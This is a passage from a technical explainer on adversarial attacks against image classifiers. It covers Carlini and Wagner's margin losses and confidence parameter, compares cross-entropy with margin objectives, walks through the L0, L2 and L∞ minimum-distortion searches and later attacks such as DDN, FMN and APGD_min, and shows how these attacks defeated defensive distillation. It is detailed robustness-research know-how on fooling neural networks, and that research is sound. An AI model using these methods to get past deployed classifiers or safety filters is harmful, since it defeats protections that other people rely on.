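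This explanation fits f4, and f2 and f3 have the same flat start. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to f1, saying that its gradient behaves like that of Fₜ, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. The slope of the targeted cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − Fₜ), which is close to −1 at the start and about −0.5 when the target ties with a single rival class. Its magnitude roughly halves, whereas the explanation requires 500,000-fold growth.

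With the signs corrected, f1 and f5 are the same function apart from a constant, so they have the same gradient everywhere. Yet the attack needed a distortion of 4.35 with f1 and only 3.58 with f5. Carlini and Wagner must have run something different from the corrected f1, or computed the two losses differently, but it is impossible to tell which from the formulas alone. The 4.35 figure is poor evidence that targeted cross-entropy is a bad loss, because f5 is targeted cross-entropy too.

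The untargeted comparison in the paper's first version is easier to interpret. There, f1 equals 1 + log F_y, and its slope with respect to the true class's logit is 1 − F_y. On a confident network this slope starts near zero and rises to about one half at the boundary, which is the growth that Carlini and Wagner describe. The untargeted f5 contains log(1 − F_y) instead, and the corresponding slope is F_y, which starts near 1. The average distortions were 2.03 for f1, 1.11 for f5 and 1.11 for f6, the logit margin, all with 100% success. Although f1 and f5 both take the logarithm of a probability, f1 produced almost twice the distortion of f5, which has a much larger slope at the start.

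The first version also attributed f1's poor performance to the logarithm of F_y having no lower limit. After the label has changed, an attack can keep lowering f1 by moving farther from the original, so gradient descent finds "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples". This is much less of a problem for a targeted attack, because targeted cross-entropy cannot fall below zero.

### The final loss and the confidence parameter

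For their attacks Carlini and Wagner chose f6 and added one parameter:

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the non-target classes, and the difference is the amount by which it exceeds the target's logit. With κ = 0, f is exactly f6. With a positive κ, f keeps decreasing after the target's logit becomes the largest, until that logit exceeds the next largest by κ.

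With logits of 10, 6 and 2 again and the second class as the target, the loss is 4 for any κ. If the attack changes the logits to 8, 9 and 2, the network outputs the target class and the difference is −1. With κ = 0, the loss is then 0 and flat, so the attack uses its remaining steps to reduce the distortion. With κ = 5, the loss is −1 and the attack keeps widening the target's lead. A lead of 5 in the logits makes the target e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as its nearest rival at temperature 1, but it requires a larger change to the image.

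Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they wanted the smallest distortion. In Carlini's code the loss is max(0, max Zᵢ − Zₜ + κ), which is the formula above plus κ and has the same gradient. The code also uses κ to check whether an attempt has worked. It subtracts κ from the target's logit and accepts the image only if that logit is still the largest. For an untargeted attack, the code uses the loss max(0, Z_y − max Zᵢ + κ), with the maximum over the classes other than the true class y.

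The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the network's logits. If a defender multiplied all the logits by 100, κ = 5 would require a lead of only 0.05 in the original logits. An attacker would have to raise κ in proportion to get a comparable margin.

Cross-entropy has no setting equivalent to κ, and its slope shrinks as the target's lead grows. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), which studies targeted adversarial examples that transfer between networks, derives the slope for two classes as 1 − Fₜ. This is 0.0067 when the target leads by 5 and 0.000045 when it leads by 10. During a cross-entropy attack, the margin rises quickly and then levels off. The slope of the margin loss stays at full size until the lead reaches κ, which the attacker chooses.

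### Cross-entropy as a margin with a smoothed max

The results for f5, f6 and f7 are close because all three compare the target's logit with the largest logit, and they differ only in how sharply they do it.

Write M for the largest of m logits, and consider this quantity for a temperature T:

S_T(Z) = T·log Σᵢ exp(Zᵢ/T)

The sum contains the term exp(M/T), and none of its m terms is larger. So the sum lies between exp(M/T) and m·exp(M/T). Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives:

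M ≤ S_T(Z) ≤ M + T·log m

S_T is therefore a smoothed max that is differentiable everywhere and exceeds the true maximum by at most T·log m. The gap is greatest when all the logits are equal and goes to zero as T goes to zero.

The cross-entropy for the target class at temperature T is J_T(x, t) = log Σᵢ exp(Zᵢ/T) − Zₜ/T. Multiplying by T gives:

T·J_T(x, t) = S_T(Z) − Zₜ

Targeted cross-entropy is, up to the factor T, a smoothed max of the logits minus the target's logit. Replacing the smoothed max with the exact max gives f6, which equals (max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ and is never negative because the exact max includes the target's logit. With ten classes, cross-entropy at T = 1 exceeds f6 by at most log 10, about 2.3.

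f7 falls between the two. Separating the target's own term from the sum, one can write targeted cross-entropy at T = 1 as softplus(S − Zₜ), where S is the smoothed max of the other classes' logits. Replacing S with the hard maximum and subtracting log 2 gives f7. With only two classes there is just one rival, nothing to smooth, and f5 and f7 are identical. In the three-class example above they differ by about 0.0003.

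Now apply this to oversized logits of the kind that defensive distillation produces, (1000, 600, 200), with the first class the true one. At T = 100 the scaled logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the smoothed max is:

100·log(e¹⁰ + e⁶ + e²) ≈ 1001.85

This is well within the bounds of 1000 and 1000 + 100·log 3 (about 1109.9). At T = 1 the smoothed max exceeds 1000 by about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, far too little for a computer to register.

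An untargeted cross-entropy attack tries to increase S_T(Z) − Z_y. When the network is confident, the true class has the largest logit, so at T = 1 the expression subtracts 1000 from a number barely above 1000. This cancellation causes the zero gradient that stops untargeted attacks on distilled networks. At T = 100 the difference is 1.85, and the gradient again gives the attack a direction.

A targeted attack on the second class minimises S_T(Z) − 600. At T = 1 this equals 400, so the terms do not cancel, and the derivatives are F₁ = 1, F₂ − 1 = −1 and F₃ = 0. These are also the derivatives of f6, so a targeted cross-entropy attack on such a network follows the same gradient as the hard margin, provided the program computes the loss directly from the logits.

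An untargeted attack can avoid the cancellation by leaving the true class out of the max. In the example, the difference Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ is 400, and its derivatives are 1, −1 and 0. The untargeted f5 also leaves out the true class but uses a smoothed max, since −log(1 − F_y) equals softplus(Z_y − the smoothed max of the other logits). It keeps its gradient in the example if the program computes it from the logits. Using logits and excluding the true class therefore protect the gradient here, even without a hard max.

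### Where cross-entropy misses an adversarial example

Dividing the logits by T fixes the numerical problem of vanishing gradients. Untargeted cross-entropy has another weakness that would remain even with exact arithmetic and a perfect optimiser, because the network may still correctly classify the input with the highest loss.

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) describes two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. The network classified the first correctly, with a true-class probability of 30.25% and a cross-entropy of 1.196. It misclassified the second, even though the true class had a higher probability, 34.74%, and the cross-entropy was lower, at 1.057. An attack that chose between them by cross-entropy would have kept the first image and discarded the one that fooled the network.

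Cross-entropy alone does not determine whether the attack has succeeded when its value lies between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of classes. If the network misclassifies an image, it assigns the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69. For a correctly classified image, that probability is more than 1/K, so the cross-entropy is below log K. The range is empty for two classes, but runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and up to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

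Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) make this into a general objection in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They argue that training can safely minimise cross-entropy because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits the error. An attacker wants to raise the error, however, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the argument and its main example.

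The example is a linear classifier with two inputs, three classes and logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The starting point is (0, −1), where the logits are (1, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. The next table compares the point that maximises cross-entropy with one that maximises the margin.

| | Highest cross-entropy | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
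| Input | (0, −0.2) | (0.57, −0.43) |
| Logits | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) |
| Probability of the true class | 0.379 | 0.399 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| Label | correct | wrong |

Cross-entropy grows fastest when the attacker lowers the true class's logit and keeps the two rival logits equal, because both rivals count towards the sum in the loss. The margin grows fastest when the attacker also raises one rival logit and lowers the other. The closest adversarial example is about 0.71 away, but an attacker moving straight along the cross-entropy direction would reach the boundary only at a distance of 1. For any perturbation budget between those two distances, the input with the highest cross-entropy is still classified correctly.

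This fault is specific to the untargeted loss. In the same example, minimising targeted cross-entropy for the third class leads to roughly (0.68, −0.57), where that class is ahead by about 0.1 and the attack succeeds. But targeted cross-entropy can also score a failed attack better than a successful one. It is lower for an input that gives the target class a probability of 0.45 and the true class 0.55 than for one that gives the target 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, although only the second is classified as the target. Once the loss drops below log 2, the target has more than half the probability, so the attack is certain to succeed.

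Robey and colleagues prove that the margin does not have this problem. For each wrong class j, they define Mⱼ = Zⱼ − Z_y. If the largest value of Mⱼ over all wrong classes and all permitted changes is positive, the change that produces it is an adversarial example. If the largest value is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Their proof holds for any classifier, but it assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, and gradient ascent on a deep network may stop well short of it.

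*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin to define the "most adversarial example" within a budget as the one where the strongest wrong class leads the true class by the most. An attacker doesn't need the largest lead when only errors are counted, since any positive lead changes the label.

### A smoothed margin and a separate search for each class

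Robey and colleagues also give a smoothed version of the margin. Written with the temperature T, where they use μ = 1/T, it is:

T·log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(Mⱼ/T)

The smoothed margin is an upper bound on the hard one, not a lower bound as they present it, because a smoothed max is never below the true maximum, as shown above for S_T. If it were a lower bound, a positive value would guarantee a misclassification. But at the point (0, −0.2) in their example, the label is correct and both wrong classes trail by 0.2, while the smoothed margin at T = 1 is positive, at −0.2 + log 2, or about 0.49.

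At T = 1 the smoothed margin is no improvement on cross-entropy. The sum of exp(Mⱼ) over the wrong classes equals (1 − F_y)/F_y, which rises exactly when F_y falls. So the smoothed margin and the untargeted cross-entropy peak at the same input, and both miss the adversarial example. Lowering the temperature fixes this. With two wrong classes the smoothing error is at most T·log 2, and the largest margin in the example is 0.13, so any T below about 0.19 guarantees that the maximum is an adversarial example.

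The mistaken inequality does little harm to Robey and colleagues' method, because it searches separately for each wrong class, using that class's unsmoothed Mⱼ. The smoothed max only sets how much weight each resulting image gets in training.

Their attack without smoothing, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs the same separate searches and keeps the image with the largest margin. They tested it on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On one of these, ten steps of BETA reduced accuracy to 43.64%, compared with 45.91% for 40 steps of projected gradient descent. On the last checkpoint from the same training run, projected gradient descent did better, reducing accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 40.21% for BETA. BETA used more computation in both cases, because taking ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes requires about 90 gradient computations.

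On nine of the strongest public CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, and took about a fifth of the time. A targeted attack with a rescaled margin loss, also limited to 30 steps, did as well as BETA or very slightly better on all nine. These results support searching each class separately with some kind of margin. They don't show how much the margin itself helps, because nobody ran the same search with targeted cross-entropy for comparison.

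### Where the hard margin misleads the search

The margin has its maximum in the right place, but a gradient search may still move in the wrong direction, because the hard max at any point depends only on the strongest rival class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) illustrates this with one input, three classes and linear logits.

For example, suppose the attacker may shift the input by any u between −1 and 1. One wrong class trails the true class by 0.5 + 0.2u, and the other by 1 − 1.5u. At u = 0 the first wrong class is closer, so an attack on the hard margin decreases u to narrow that gap. The gap is still 0.3 when the attack reaches the limit at u = −1. Increasing u instead would have let the other wrong class overtake the true one at about u = 0.67.

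Untargeted cross-entropy succeeds in this case because its gradient combines both gaps, and the second closes so much faster that the attack moves right from the start. The same smoothing that puts the maximum of cross-entropy in the wrong place in Robey's example helps the search here.

Random starting points only sometimes help the hard margin. The 2019 paper gives a more extreme version of its example in which an ordinary margin attack with two restarts succeeds 25% of the time. Using the same two restarts to target each wrong class separately succeeds every time.

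Carlini and Wagner's main attack is targeted, so it does not have to choose between wrong classes. If the logits are linear in the input, the targeted loss max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Zₜ is a maximum of linear functions minus another linear function, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. Under the same assumption, the untargeted loss Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ is concave, and minimising it can lead to different corners of the allowed input region depending on the starting point. Real networks are not linear, so a targeted attack can still get stuck in a local minimum.

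A targeted margin has its own drawback when there are many classes. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a gradient-free attack that makes random changes to an image and keeps those that improve a loss. The attack uses the margin when untargeted, but for targeted attacks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it uses the target's cross-entropy. The paper's stated reason is that cross-entropy involves the scores of all the classes, so improving it raises the target relative to every one of them. A change that pushes down hundreds of rivals but not the strongest lowers the cross-entropy without improving the margin. The resulting attack always succeeded on an Inception-v3 network and needed 1.5 times fewer queries than its nearest competitor, but this comparison of whole attacks gives little evidence of how much the loss contributed.

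### Comparing networks by their loss

A loss that guides an attack well can still be a poor measure of how robust a network is. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study the effects of ranking networks by their average loss under the worst permitted attack. The attacker has either a fixed budget for each image or a shared budget to divide among the images.

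Their first theorem gives a requirement for this ranking to always agree with the ranking by robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack. The loss must take one fixed value for every correct answer and a higher fixed value for every wrong one, apart from an offset that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and its rescaled form all vary among correct answers, so none of them meets this requirement. A second theorem shows that with any of these losses, a classifier that the attacker can fool almost every time may have a lower worst-case loss than one that the attacker can never fool.

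The average margin loss can make a worse network look better, because one very confident correct answer can outweigh many narrow errors. Suppose that under the worst attack, network A keeps the true class ahead by 0.1 on every image, so its average loss is −0.1. Network B lets a wrong class lead by 0.01 on 99 images out of 100 and keeps the true class ahead by 100 on the last. Its average loss is about −0.99, which looks far better than A's, although B misclassifies 99% of the images.

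Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error. This result does not contradict the proof by Robey and colleagues. For one image and one network, the sign of the margin determines whether the label is wrong, and the attacker needs nothing more. An average over many images also depends on the sizes of the margins. An evaluation can avoid this problem by using the loss only to search for adversarial examples, then counting the labels that changed or measuring the distortion needed to change them.

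## How the attack searches for the smallest change

An attack that uses the margin loss still has to reach the target class with as small a change as possible. Carlini and Wagner wrote a separate search for each of the three distances, L0, L2 and L∞. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and the L∞ attack reuses most of the L2 attack's parts.

### The L2 attack step by step

For an image x and a target class t, the L2 attack looks for a list of numbers w, one per pixel value, that minimises this expression:

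‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. The search then runs as follows:

1. Pick a value for c, usually a small one such as 0.01.
2. Start w at the original image or at a random point near it.
3. Run up to 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser on w, and keep the closest image that the network classifies as t.
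4. If this c produced an adversarial example, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
5. After a set number of values of c, take the closest adversarial example from all the runs.
6. Round its pixels to whole grey levels.

The attack uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that gradient, so each coordinate gets its own step length. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three optimisers found equally small changes, but Adam was much faster, converging to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

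Any of these optimisers can get stuck in a local minimum, so step 2 uses random starting points. The attack draws them uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a typical starting point is almost as far from the original as that example is. Restarts seem to help only modestly, since they did little to close the gap between the attack's results and the true minima that Reluplex found.

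### Choosing c

If c is too small, the search stops before the image reaches the target class. If c is too large, distance has little effect on the first steps, and the search tends to end at a point on the boundary that is farther from the original image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with the hard margin f6 and values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the changes got larger.

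Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, this gave a distortion within 5% of the best that any c produced, and in 98% of cases within 30%. These figures compare the attack only with itself at its best c, so they don't measure how far the distortion is from the true minimum.

The best c also varies widely from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues plotted the best values that the attack found on MNIST, which ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed a higher c than ordinary ones. A fixed value would fail on many images and change many others more than necessary, so the attack searches for c separately for each image. With nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each,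 one image can take 90,000 gradient computations. Some runs stop early, but the average on MNIST was still 54,007.

### Is the penalty form equivalent to the original problem?

Carlini and Wagner say that minimising distance plus c·f is equivalent to finding the closest image in the target class, meaning that the two problems have the same solution for some c. They don't prove this, and whether it is true depends on the shape of f.

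In an example attack with one adjustable number u, the target's logit trails the largest other logit by 4 − 2u. The attack succeeds once u reaches 2, so the smallest successful change is u = 2. The table gives the value of u that minimises u² + c·f for three choices of f: the hinge (4 − 2u)⁺ (f6), the square of that hinge, and the softplus version (f7).

| c | Hinge (f6) | Squared hinge | Softplus (f7) |
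|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.995 | 3.64 |

With the hinge, any c of 2 or more gives the exact answer. Its slope is constant up to the boundary and zero beyond it, so a large enough c pushes the image to the boundary and no further. The squared hinge flattens out as it approaches the boundary, so the distance term always stops the image slightly short. Softplus keeps falling after the boundary, so only c = 4 works, and a larger c overshoots.

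With softplus, sometimes no value of c works. If the margin fell ten times as steeply after u = 2 as before it, keeping the minimum at 2 would require c to be at least 4 to stop the image from falling short and at most 0.4 to stop it from overshooting. Carlini and Wagner require only that f be zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded. Both softplus and the squared hinge meet that requirement, so it is too weak to support the claim.

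For the hinge, the argument extends to any number of pixels. If the closest image in the target class is at distance d, its total score is d². An image at a smaller distance r, where the target class still trails by a margin M, scores r² + c·M. The penalty form has the right solution if c exceeds (d² − r²)/M for every such image. A finite c can be large enough unless M shrinks towards zero much faster than r approaches d.

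This cannot happen on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Carlini and Wagner trained. These networks consist of linear layers, max pooling and ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The logits are therefore made up of finitely many linear pieces, so the margin cannot flatten out gradually as it nears zero. The claim is correct for f6 on these networks, as long as some valid image belongs to the target class.

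In theory, any c above the threshold works equally well, but this is true only at the true minimum, which gradient descent may not find. In the experiment on MNIST, the changes grew once c passed 1, and this increase came from the optimiser rather than the penalty. Searching for the smallest successful c helps gradient descent find smaller changes.

### Keeping the pixels in range

Szegedy and colleagues had used an optimiser with built-in support for limits on pixel values. Adam lacks this, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing the limits.

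Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner worried that this would work poorly with an optimiser that uses momentum, since clipping changes the image but not the optimiser's record of past steps.

The attack can also leave the variables free and clip inside the objective, replacing f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)), where δ is the change. This keeps the optimiser's record consistent, but a pixel can drift to 1.3, for example, where small movements have no effect on the clipped image. The derivative of f for that pixel is then zero, so f does not push the pixel below 1 even when that would help. If the attack also measures distance on the clipped image, the distance term does not push the pixel back either.

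The change of variables with tanh is a smooth version of this clipping. Near w = 0, the curve ½(tanh(w) + 1) is almost the straight line ½ + w/2. Further out, it bends towards 0 or 1 but never reaches them. At w = 1.6, the straight line gives 1.3, which clipping reduces to 1, and the slope there is zero. The tanh curve gives 0.96 with a slope of 0.075, so the optimiser still has a gradient to follow.

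The slope equals 2x′(1 − x′), so it becomes very small near the limits. A pixel at 0.001 moves by only 0.002 per unit of w, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black. For a perfectly black pixel, w would have to be minus infinity, which Carlini and Wagner avoid by multiplying tanh by slightly more than ½.

With f6 on MNIST, the average L2 distortions were:

| Method | Easiest target | Average case | Hardest target |
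|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping in the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Projection and tanh were within about 2% of each other in all three cases, and projection was slightly better in two of them. These runs used Adam, so the possible conflict between projection and momentum did not visibly hurt the results. Clipping inside the objective was 18% worse than tanh in the average case and 24% worse for the hardest targets. The flat regions it creates seem to be a real problem, which both projection and tanh solve. The tanh formula makes any optimiser usable, but it explains little of the attack's strength.

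### Rounding to a valid image

An image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the optimiser works with continuous values. Rounding moves a value by up to half a grey level. This hardly affects a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1, which moves every pixel by about 25 levels, and earlier papers had mostly ignored the rounding.

Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels matters much more for a minimum-distortion attack. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 by 299 colour images, or 268,203 values. Their average total L2 change for the easiest targets was 0.32, which is about a sixth of a grey level per value if spread evenly. Rounding would then return every value to the original and undo the attack.

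If rounding stops an adversarial example from working, Carlini and Wagner search greedily among the valid images nearby, changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. They report that this search never failed, and they count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, because it stays constant under almost every small step. Carlini and Wagner get around this by elimination. They begin with every pixel free to change and repeat three steps:

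1. Run the L2 attack on the free pixels to get an adversarial example x + δ.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to the attack's success.
3. Return the least useful pixel to its original value and freeze it there.

When the L2 attack can no longer succeed, the last successful set of pixels is the answer.

The estimate in step 2 multiplies the pixel's change δᵢ by the gradient gᵢ of the loss at x + δ. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and lowers the margin by 2 per unit of change, while another has changed by 0.6 and lowers it by only 0.1 per unit. Their contributions are 1 and 0.06, so the attack freezes the second pixel even though it changed more. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

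The published rule needs two small corrections. It freezes the pixel with the smallest gᵢ·δᵢ, but this product is negative when a change lowers the loss, so the rule as printed would freeze the most helpful pixel. Also, when κ = 0, the gradient of f is zero once the attack has succeeded, because f is cut off at zero. The attack must instead use the gradient of the margin without the cut-off, and freeze the pixel whose change reduces that margin least.

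For each L2 run, the attack starts c at 10⁻⁴ and doubles it until the run succeeds or c exceeds 10¹⁰. Each run starts from the previous solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. With this starting point, the L0 attack takes about as long as a single L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much longer on ImageNet.

JSMA adds changed pixels instead of eliminating them. It makes its early choices using the gradient at images the network still classifies correctly, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack judges each pixel by its role in a working adversarial example. Both methods are greedy, and Carlini and Wagner's attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it may miss a different, smaller set of pixels that would also work.

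### The L∞ attack

Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they minimised c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change and its gradient is zero for all the others.

Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, and that f would fall if either changed more. The penalty applies only to the larger change, so a step might lower the first to 0.48 while f pushes the second up to 0.51. The penalty then applies only to the second, and the next step returns the pair to 0.50 and 0.49. The search can repeat this indefinitely without permanently reducing either change.

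Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

With τ = 0.45, both pixels in the example exceed the threshold, so the penalty pushes both down at once. (The published formula has δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave pixels free to get darker by any amount. The absolute value is almost certainly intended.)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when some change stays above τ. As in the L0 attack, the constant c starts very low and doubles after each failure. Getting τ below a single grey level would take 53 reductions. Because each search starts from the last solution, the whole attack still takes only about as long as one L2 attack.

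The L2 attack always trades distance off against misclassification, whereas in the L∞ attack both terms of the objective are zero for any image that fools the network and stays within τ. Any such image is therefore a minimum for every positive c. The L∞ attack is in effect a series of attacks, each with a smaller fixed limit on distance, and later attacks applied the same idea to the other norms.

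### Later minimum-distortion attacks

The main drawback of the L2 attack was its cost, most of which comes from repeating the whole optimisation for each c. One early successor left that part alone. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, wanted changes that are small in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This norm favours changing fewer pixels. They added it to the objective with a weight β:

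minimise c·f(x′) + β·‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖²

Chen and colleagues added an L1 penalty, weighted by β, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. They first kept the original attack's tanh change of variables and Adam optimizer, and found that the penalty had almost no effect. On MNIST with random targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distortion only from 22.46 to 22.27.

They then replaced both with iterative shrinkage-thresholding. After each gradient step on the other two terms, this method resets any pixel within β of its original value to that value, moves every other pixel closer to its original by β, and clips the result. With β = 0.01, a change of 0.008 becomes 0 and a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04. The same increase in β now reduced the L1 distortion from 22.63 to 13.56, while the L2 distortion rose from 1.95 to 2.40. EAD made the changes sparser but still needed all the computation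 for the binary search over c.

DDN, the "decoupled direction and norm" attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, removes c altogether. It keeps a current radius ε, starting at 1, and does the following at each step:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and scale it to a fixed length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Add this step to the current change δ.
3. If the current image is adversarial, shrink ε by 5%. If not, enlarge it by 5%.
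4. Rescale δ to have length exactly ε, then clip and round the pixels.

The radius grows or shrinks depending only on the label, so the attack no longer has to balance a loss against a distance. Scaling the gradient also makes cross-entropy much less objectionable, though it would not help on a distilled network where the gradient is exactly zero. Once the attack is at the boundary, ε alternates between growing and shrinking, and each pair of steps reduces it by 0.25%.

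On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN came within 5% of the average distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack reached with 54,007 gradient computations. DDN took 1.5 seconds for a batch of 1,000 images, compared with 857 seconds for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, DDN took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

With 100 steps and a single c, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached the hardest MNIST targets only 31.7% of the time. Dividing the steps among four values of c raised this to 69.9%, while DDN succeeded every time with the same total number of steps. This supports the view that the search over c takes most of the computation, but DDN also changed the loss, the step lengths and the rounding, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

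An attack can also keep the penalty and adjust its weight during a single run. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such attack, called ALMA. The weight rises while the image is still classified correctly and falls once the attack has succeeded. Updating the weight at every step made it fluctuate, so ALMA uses a running average. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final L2 distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA needs 100 or 1,000 steps in total instead of a full run for each c. Unlike DDN, it does not depend on the geometry of L2, and it works with measures of perceived colour difference, for which projection would be awkward.

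*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the DDN approach to L0, L1 and L∞. DDN always stretches or shrinks the change to length ε, which Pintor and colleagues thought restricts the search too much when the change is sparse. Their attack, FMN, projects the change back only when it exceeds ε. For L0, this means keeping the ε largest changes and undoing the rest. FMN also returns to the margin between logits and adjusts ε by smaller amounts over time.

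FMN does not need a starting value for ε either. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear, much as DeepFool does. For L∞, the estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the true class leads by 4 and that sum is 20, the first radius is 0.2. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on the radius so the first steps can explore freely.

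Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes through the network that each L2 attack needed to get within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 passes. On an undefended MNIST network, FMN needed 16, DDN 12 and the Carlini-Wagner attack 110. On a network trained to resist L∞ attacks, the counts were 94, 136 and 799. DDN had already achieved most of the reduction relative to Carlini-Wagner, and FMN's main contribution was to extend it to other norms.

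These successors share some features. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, and nearly all the best ones made the step size independent of the gradient's size. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step length, and only some used Adam or momentum. Because the benchmark compared whole attacks, it does not prove that any one feature made them better. The results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that Adam made the search faster but did not find better solutions.

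The newest of these methods builds on APGD (Auto-PGD), a fixed-budget form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step length. To find a minimum distance with APGD, an evaluator had to run it repeatedly with different budgets. In tests on MNIST by Rony, Granger and colleagues, one version used this way took about 12,000 forward and 12,000 backward passes per image.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, replaced the repeated runs with a single run in which the radius changes. Their version, APGD_min, estimates the first radius as FMN does. It then shrinks the radius towards the best distance so far after each success and enlarges it after each failure. The step length changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve the step length and restart from the best adversarial example. Each run has a limit of 500 steps, or 1,000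 forward and backward passes combined.

Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of passes among seven attacks, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and APGD_min but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. For L2, it divided 12,000 passes into 3,300 for the basic runs, 4,000 for restarts from random points and 4,700 for runs aimed at particular wrong classes. A single search takes far less computation than it did in 2016, but trying different starting points and target classes still finds smaller changes that one search misses.

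## How the attacks broke defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence twice in the summer of 2016. In July they repaired JSMA, the attack the defence had originally stopped, and in August they applied their three new attacks.

### The repaired JSMA

Both existing versions of JSMA fail on a distilled network, one because it weighs every class equally and the other, which uses softmax outputs, because of underflow. In their July note, Carlini and Wagner kept the softmax but first divided the logits by the training temperature:

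F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T)

Dividing the logits has the same effect as running the network at the temperature used in training. It brings the logits back to an ordinary size, so the probabilities no longer round to 0 and 1. The softmax then gives almost no weight to classes that have no chance of becoming the output. The order of the classes stays the same, so any image that fools the network with divided logits also fools the deployed one.

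They also changed how the attack scores pixels, from −α·β to α − β, and had it choose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The score for a pixel p became:

2·∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

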